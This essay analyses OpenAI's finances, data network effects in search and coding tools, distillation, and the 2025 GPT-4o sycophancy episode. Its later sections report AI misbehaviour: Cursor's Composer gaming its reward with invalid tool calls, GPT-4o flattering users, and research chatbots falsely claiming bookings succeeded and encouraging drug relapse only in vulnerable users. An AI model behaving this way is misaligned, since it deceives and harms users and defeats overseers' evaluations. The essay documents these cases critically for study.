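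Musk's side argued that the money changed the mission. His lawyer pointed to Brockman's private journal, which mentioned a possible personal gain of $1 billion from a for-profit OpenAI. OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces that cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced the text to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The shorter statement does not prove that OpenAI became less careful, but the founders had clearly lost their freedom from financial pressure.

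The jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late, without choosing between these accounts. The judge dismissed his claims.

Musk's lawyer raised one realistic alternative at the trial, asking Altman why OpenAI had not sought donations when Stanford University had raised over $3 billion in a single year. Donations on that scale might have paid for OpenAI's plans in 2019, when it was talking about spending billions over several years. But few donors would have given a young laboratory as much as Stanford's donors give, and $3 billion would not cover one month of OpenAI's losses in late 2026.

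OpenAI wrote in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled even if it only helped others build safe AGI. A laboratory with that aim could have studied safety or advised governments on a much smaller budget. OpenAI needed investors only for its more ambitious plan to build AGI itself. The company argued that nobody listens to a laboratory behind the frontier, which is plausible, but any developer in a race could say the same.

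### The postponed listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In June it announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A listing would give OpenAI access to far more money than private investors can supply. But the journalist Kevin Roose, quoted by Futurism, argued that slowing the release of new models would already be difficult after such large investments, and would become much harder once index funds and retirees owned the shares.

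In September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), he said that OpenAI first had to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. He also called it unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Later that month, he said OpenAI would not hurry to list until it could make "confident safety decisions" (*OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, Marketplace, 2026). This reason makes sense because a private company does not have to justify a delayed product to the stock market every quarter.

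But OpenAI had been moving towards a later date before Altman gave this explanation. In June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, amid volatile markets and a sharp fall in SpaceX's shares, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if business went well. She added that the March funding gave it flexibility, as Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* reports. At the time, OpenAI's losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. OpenAI had no fixed date for a listing, so Altman's September announcement only ruled out an early one.

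OpenAI's finances also gave it reasons to avoid public scrutiny. It lost $39 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* attributes the delay to Anthropic's own listing, but that listing took place in November, two months after Altman's announcement.

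Both motives could have been real. The year's accidents with AI agents and the resignations of safety researchers gave Altman new reasons for caution, and with $122 billion raised, he could afford to act on them. The postponement would be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI had urgently needed the money and investors had been eager to buy. The delay also did not slow OpenAI's products. Exame (2026) reported in September that the company was still releasing models and expanding its services for businesses.

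Staying private left OpenAI dependent on private investors, who became harder to please. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December, weak demand had forced it to seek $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Its earlier rounds since ChatGPT had usually beaten their targets. Investors can evidently still refuse OpenAI, but the objections they gave were to its valuation and its losses.

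## Whether user data compounds in search, chatbots and coding tools

Investors might accept OpenAI's losses if they believed that its users gave it a lead no rival could close. People who use ChatGPT leave a record of what they ask and how they react to the answers. If OpenAI can use this record to improve ChatGPT, the better product will attract more people, who will leave more records. Economists call this loop a data network effect. If it is strong, whoever attracts a crowd first will probably keep it, so each developer has much more reason to release before its rivals than if the effect is weak.

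### Two ways to learn from users

The loop has four steps. People do something the company can record, such as clicking a link or rejecting a suggestion. The company uses the records to improve its product. Customers notice the improvement. Some of them then switch from a rival, which gives the company more records to use. The loop stops if any step fails, for example because the records contain little that the company didn't already know.

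An ordinary network effect doesn't require a company to learn from user data. A telephone becomes more useful when your friends buy one, even if the manufacturer never finds out how they use it.

Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023) models companies that compete by learning from customers. It distinguishes across-user learning, where data from some customers improve the product for others, from within-user learning, where data about one customer improve the product only for that customer. Oxera's *Is knowledge power?*, an article based on Hagiu and Wright's research, gives self-driving cars as an example of a product that becomes more accurate as more people use it. A smart thermostat, by contrast, adapts to the household that owns it.

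Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) explains that only across-user learning produces a data network effect. It can give a large company a lead over its rivals, because a new customer benefits from what the product learned from earlier customers. Within-user learning creates switching costs. A household that changes its thermostat has to teach the new one its habits, so it may stay with a slightly worse product. These costs help both small and large manufacturers keep their customers, but they give a new buyer no reason to prefer the manufacturer with the most customers.

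Hagiu and Wright think it is "usually wrong" to assume, as executives often do, that customer data will let a company pull further ahead until its competitors no longer matter. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes this judgment from their Harvard Business Review article. In their model, the advantage depends on how quickly each company learns, how much data it already has and what customers believe about its product.

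### When the loop compounds

Suppose that a product's error rate is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the number of users and b measures how quickly the product improves with use. Ten times as many users multiply the error rate by 10^(−b). At b = 0.1 that is about 0.79, so errors fall by 21%. At b = 0.5 it is about 0.32, so they fall by 68%. For a product that starts with a million users and an error rate of 10%, the two curves look like this:

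| Users | Error rate at b = 0.1 | Error rate at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 10% |
| 10 million | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 5.0% | 0.3% |

On the slow curve, a company needs a thousand times as many users to halve its errors. A rival with a tenth of the users can catch up by cutting its errors by 21% in some other way, such as with a better algorithm. On the fast curve, the same rival makes three times as many errors as the leader, which is much harder to make up. But even the fast curve flattens. Going from 100 million users to a billion removes only 0.7 errors in every hundred requests, and many people would not notice.

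The loop also depends on how strongly customers respond. Let k be the percentage by which a company's user base grows when it cuts its errors by 1%. A company that attracts 1% more users cuts its errors by about b%, which brings in about another b × k% of users. If b × k is less than 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total gain is 1/(1 − b × k) times the original gain. If b × k is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink, and the company keeps growing until it runs out of customers or the curve flattens.

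With k = 2, an advertising campaign that initially attracts 1% more users eventually attracts 1.25% more on the slow curve. On the fast curve, b × k equals 1, so each gain in users leads to another of the same size. Leaders usually benefit less in practice than under this formula, because user data cannot fix every error and old data lose value as the world changes.

### What clicks do for a search engine

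Search engines have recorded clicks for decades, so they offer the best evidence on whether user data compounds. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up. Google handles around 90% of the world's searches, and economists disagree about how much of its success comes from having so many clicks to learn from.

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues used Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich, to test whether more user data improves search results. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data from past searches that the algorithm could use. Assessors then rated the results without knowing where they came from. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries but hardly changed those for popular ones.

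The assessors also rated results from Google and Bing for the same German queries. Cliqz did about as well as Google on popular queries, so a small company could evidently write a good algorithm. It did much worse on rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic. Klein and colleagues also describe a trial in which a small Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's data. People then clicked on its search suggestions 4.6% less often.

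Bing would gain much less from extra data than Cliqz did. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year. Each time the number of searches doubled, changes in ranking raised the share of searches that led to a click on the top result by roughly the same small amount. The paper estimates that access to Google's data would raise this share from 23.5% to 24.8%.

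That access would give Bing about nine times as many searches to learn from. If every search without a click on the top result counted as an error, the error rate would fall from 76.5% to 75.2%, and b would be only about 0.008. This understates b, because many of those searches did not actually fail. But b would reach 0.1 only if the failures that better data could fix made up less than about 7% of all searches.

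The results for Cliqz and Bing are compatible. If each doubling of data helps by a similar amount, Bing would gain only about three doublings from adding Google's data to its own, while a very small engine would gain many more. Data can therefore keep newcomers out without giving the largest company much of an edge over the second largest.

### Why people stay with Google

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches. The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, so people weren't staying with Google because of the trouble of changing a setting.

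The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. At $10, 58% of the Google users switched. After the two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again without payment, and 33% of the switchers stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, so they had used Google partly because they had never tried anything else.

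A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back afterward. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept it said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

People also seemed to care little about the quality of results, which click data improve. The extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some participants. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The true drop could have been as large as 9 points.

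When Allcott and colleagues combined these findings in a simulation, the data loop amplified other changes in market share by only about 1% (b × k was about 0.01, in the terms used above). Forcing Google to share its data with Bing left Google's share at 88.9%. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%, but Google stayed far ahead because most people still preferred it.

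The participants were better educated and richer than the average American. The researchers describe their estimates about data as speculative. Microsoft supplied the Bing records, and three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, but another has consulted for Google in litigation. When the researchers repeated the simulation with the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed, data sharing still had only a minor effect.

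A US court has nevertheless chosen data sharing as a remedy. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how people interact with results. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he allowed it to keep paying other companies to make its search engine the default, as long as the contracts are not exclusive.

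If Allcott and colleagues are right, the data-sharing order will do little for Bing, and Google's default payments matter more. Google spends about $26 billion a year on these payments. Defaults keep many people from finding out whether they would like an alternative. Small search engines could gain more from the order, since they have the most to learn about rare queries. Klein and colleagues think data sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. European Union rules in force since March 2024 already give other search engines the right to ask Google for such data.

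### Accepted and rejected code

A click on a search result is a quick judgement that the search engine can use immediately. Chatbot users give less useful signals because they rarely report whether an answer was right and often do not know. Programmers using coding tools are better judges because they can see whether a suggestion is what they wanted and whether the program runs.

Cursor, a code editor launched in 2023, uses this kind of feedback to train the model behind Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version to users and collect their reactions, which it uses to train the next version.

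The training gives each outcome a score. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours suggestions that programmers accept more than a quarter of the time and discourages the rest.

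The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they worked as much. They had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, which makes the editor more pleasant to use, but these figures don't show that the model could write code its predecessor couldn't.

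Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company can release an improved version every five hours, so small gains might add up, though it has not published how they accumulate over months.

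User reactions are also an imperfect measure of good work. Composer's training at first ignored any attempt in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring. OpenAI had more trouble with a 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which training on users' approval helped make ChatGPT flatter people.

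This is across-user learning, because one programmer's rejection changes what the model suggests to everyone. A newcomer with few users could not collect nearly as many reactions as Cursor. But Cursor compared its new models only with its own earlier ones, so it is unclear how far behind a company with a tenth of the data would be. An experiment like the one at Cliqz, which varied the amount of user data and kept the training method fixed, would answer this, but no AI developer has published one for a leading model.

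### SpaceX buys Cursor

In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding product to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. It also told investors that Cursor's data on programmers' requests, design decisions and working methods could improve its Grok models, according to the Free Press Journal.

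Cursor had many users, but Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that in April the company said a shortage of computing capacity was limiting its models. When its sale to SpaceX closed in August, Cursor emphasised its access to what it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. If user data alone could keep a company ahead, Cursor would have had less need to join a company with more compute.

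The price SpaceX paid is a poor guide to what the data are worth. The company also gained engineers, customers and a business whose revenue had grown to roughly $4 billion a year, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. It paid entirely in its own highly valued shares.

Cursor and SpaceX had already trained a model together, Grok 4.5, which came out in July. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* says the training data included trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from programmers' work with AI agents in Cursor. This is the clearest case of a leading developer using customer data on a very large scale. But the companies also used scientific problems, research papers and difficult practice tasks, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that they used tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. They have not said how well the model would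 have done without Cursor's data.

### Conversations and memory

Chatbot developers also want their users' data. In July 2024 the social network X began training Grok on users' posts and their chats with Grok unless they opted out, as ZDNET's *Elon Musk's X now trains Grok on your data by default* reports. Anthropic had set itself apart by not training on ordinary users' chats by default. In August 2025 it changed its terms and asked people with free or paid personal accounts whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions, with the permission switch already on. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and 30 days if they refuse.

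The change somewhat hurt Anthropic's reputation for privacy, so the company must have thought the data useful. But the change did not apply to business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's income and often do the most demanding work. More use therefore doesn't always mean more training data, since a developer can double its sales to banks and law firms without gaining the right to train on their documents.

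Memory features are a form of within-user learning. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a person's past conversations, and Claude gained a memory feature later that year. A chatbot that knows your job, your family and how you like your letters written is more useful to you, but not to other users. Memory therefore makes people reluctant to leave, but it doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

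How reluctant users become to switch chatbots depends on whether they can take the information it has stored about them. Anthropic lets people copy their stored memories from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini into Claude, and export them from Claude as well. A written summary is easy to move, but years of conversations, files and connected accounts are harder to transfer. Habit may matter at least as much, as it does in search. If so, ChatGPT could still have the most users long after it stopped being the best chatbot.

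### Where the capability comes from

No developer has published how much of its best model's ability comes from user data, but most of the available evidence suggests that the share is small. Microsoft was testing GPT-4 on Bing users in 2022, so the model's main abilities cannot have come from the data that ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users later produced. Even with those users, ChatGPT fell behind Gemini on important benchmarks in 2025. Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI and still overtook OpenAI on revenue.

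Compute is the largest input, because it determines how much a model can learn in pretraining and how much further training it can get afterwards. Developers also pay for data by licensing archives and hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems and grade answers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies such work.

Synthetic tasks, which developers create for training, have become central in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Although Cursor has many users, it trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than its user, so they use real users' reactions to supply what the simulation misses. User data thus seem to refine a model's behaviour more than they create its abilities, although they matter more in a narrow product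 such as Tab.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the result ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's further training was valuable, but much of the model's basic ability came from a developer that had no access to Cursor's users.

User data may have larger indirect effects. Conversations show developers what people want and where a model fails, and staff can then create practice tasks for those weaknesses. Users also bring in revenue, which a developer can spend on compute to train a better model and attract more customers, even if it never trains on their conversations. Because this loop depends on money, a newcomer with rich investors can join it at any point.

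### Distillation

A developer that does learn something valuable from its users may find it hard to stop competitors from copying it. In distillation, a company sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, often through the same paid service that other customers use, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company never sees the original users' data, but it copies some of what the stronger model learned from that data.

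*DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from DeepSeek, compared two ways of making the same medium-sized model better at mathematics. The model solved 47% of the questions on a US competition exam after training by trial and error on problems, and 72.6% after training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The second method used about 800,000 examples, far fewer than the requests a popular chatbot handles every day.

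OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, some of what American developers had learned may have reached Cursor through Kimi.

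It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites a US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in promoting their own account. A company still needs good engineers, a capable starting model and a lot of compute to use the copied answers.

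American companies distil one another's models too. Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models and called the practice an industry standard, according to AI Central. In August, OpenAI cited this admission in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, which announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. On that day, however, OpenAI extended Cursor's access for an unspecified time, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

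Developers can forbid distillation in their terms, look for suspicious accounts and cut off customers they distrust. But they earn money by answering questions, and a copier's questions can look like an ordinary customer's. A developer that learns continuously from its users would stay somewhat ahead, because a copier gets only the abilities the model has at the time of copying. That advantage might last months, which gives the leader a reason to release its next model quickly. The leader could also keep its best model for internal deployment, so that competitors cannot buy its answers.

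## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

User data can also make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, using training based partly on users' ratings, and the new version flattered them. It praised weak ideas, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and, more fully, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

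### A new reward signal

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how heavily each signal is weighted.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and customer feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

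A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer. People give one when an answer is right, but also when it pleases them, and usually before they can know how the advice will turn out. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on this short-term feedback.

### How flattery wins

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a business plan is any good. An accurate answer points out the plan's flaws and scores 0.8 for quality but only 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If the total score is quality + *w* × approval, the winner depends on the weight *w*:

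| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

Flattery raises the approval score by 0.5 and lowers the quality score by 0.2, so it increases the total score whenever *w*, the weight on approval, is above 0.4. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 may only want the company to listen more to its customers, but training will then select flattery even if nobody wanted it.

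The flattering answer can also score higher when the weight on approval stays the same. At *w* = 0.3, the accurate answer scores 0.92 and the flattering one 0.87. If another change halves the influence of the quality score, the flattering answer leads by 0.57 to 0.52. This is close to what OpenAI thinks happened, although real training involves far more answers and signals, and the model's behaviour shifts gradually.

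### Why OpenAI released the update

Before release, OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that staff run on a new model, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause.

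Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this as the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

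*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had produced many candidate versions of the update, and the one they called HH stood out in the A/B test because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user.

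The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the New York Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had good reason to expect a sycophantic chatbot, even though they didn't want one. They could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

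OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained, and one showed ChatGPT responding that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But the March version was also better at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose those gains. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, but it knowingly kept a milder form of it to preserve abilities that helped it compete.

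### Facebook's news feed

Facebook had a similar experience with a proxy in 2018. That January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour posts that led to conversation among friends and family. He said this would improve people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, the new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment.

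Angry posts did well under this formula because people comment on things that annoy them. Facebook's own researchers warned about the effect, and political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more negative messages as a result. The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce interaction between users. A Facebook vice president replied that people will exploit any such formula and the company had a team to limit the damage.

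On Facebook, publishers and politicians had to discover which posts earned the most points. Reinforcement learning automatically finds which responses score highest, so a chatbot's behavior can change within a single update. OpenAI also corrected its mistake much faster than Facebook did, partly because the update's flattery was so crude that users laughed at it. Subtler flattery might have taken longer to correct.

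### Experiments with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings. The researchers took a small open model that already had safety training, let it talk to users played by other language models, and repeatedly trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

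In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

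The most worrying result came when only 2% of the users in this second task rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not differ from the original model's. A developer that looked only at averages would probably have missed the problem.

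Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. They added examples of safe behaviour, making up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

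The researchers had instructed some simulated users to reward harmful advice, so we cannot infer from the experiments how many real people would do so. The experiments do show that a few such users are enough to cause a problem for a developer. The researchers found similar effects in larger models but did not test real users, partly because doing so might have been unethical.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies models that compete for an audience. Moloch is a god of child sacrifice, and some writers use his name for contests in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with rivals. The researchers gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, 1,024 descriptions of real products and had them write competing sales pitches for each. Twenty simulated customers with different life stories chose between the pitches, and each model was then trained on the winning pitches. The researchers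 did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

The researchers tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the more successful of their two training methods, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. A trained model that was no better than the original would win 50% of its contests against it.

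| Task | Model | Share of contests won | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where false content almost tripled, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so competing for attention does not always make a model less honest.

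El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and one by the trained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which closely matches the simulation. This suggests that simulated customers can predict which descriptions real customers prefer. It doesn't show that real customers would reward a false claim after buying the product and discovering the truth.

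The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

### What flattery does to real users

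In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested real people. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the advisers did. They also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

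In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic model, which endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, or a less agreeable one. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

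Yet people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality. A developer that ran an A/B test on these two models would probably have released the more harmful one. The experiment measured what people intended to do immediately after one conversation, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts or whether fewer of them actually apologised.

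These findings weaken the argument that customers will punish a bad product. When a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his quarrel with his sister is her fault, he is satisfied with the answer even though much of the harm falls on her.

### Engagement after the update

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and challenged delusional beliefs.

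Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to the New York Times, he told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could behave more like a friend again, and users can now choose a personality for it.

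OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. This is partly true, but the number of people who return is another proxy for usefulness. A person may come back because the chatbot solved a problem or became a substitute for friends. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since people who are already lonely may use it more.

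The available tests suggest that GPT-5 was an improvement over GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. Researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

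OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. It found heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Many of these people may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI would need the same figures for GPT-4o to tell whether the new model helped.

### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

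The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his life, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and smaller companies such as Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions. The attorneys general complained of "sycophantic and delusional" answers and cited at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

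Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic in order to prolong conversations, collect more training data and sell more expensive subscriptions. It describes Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough, and who bought a subscription to develop it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages.

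Brooks's case is evidence that flattery can bring in money, but not that OpenAI designed it for that purpose. OpenAI's published rules said its models should avoid sycophancy, and the company withdrew HH within days. The strongest evidence for the state is that OpenAI tracked how often people returned and that it released HH despite its own testers' doubts.

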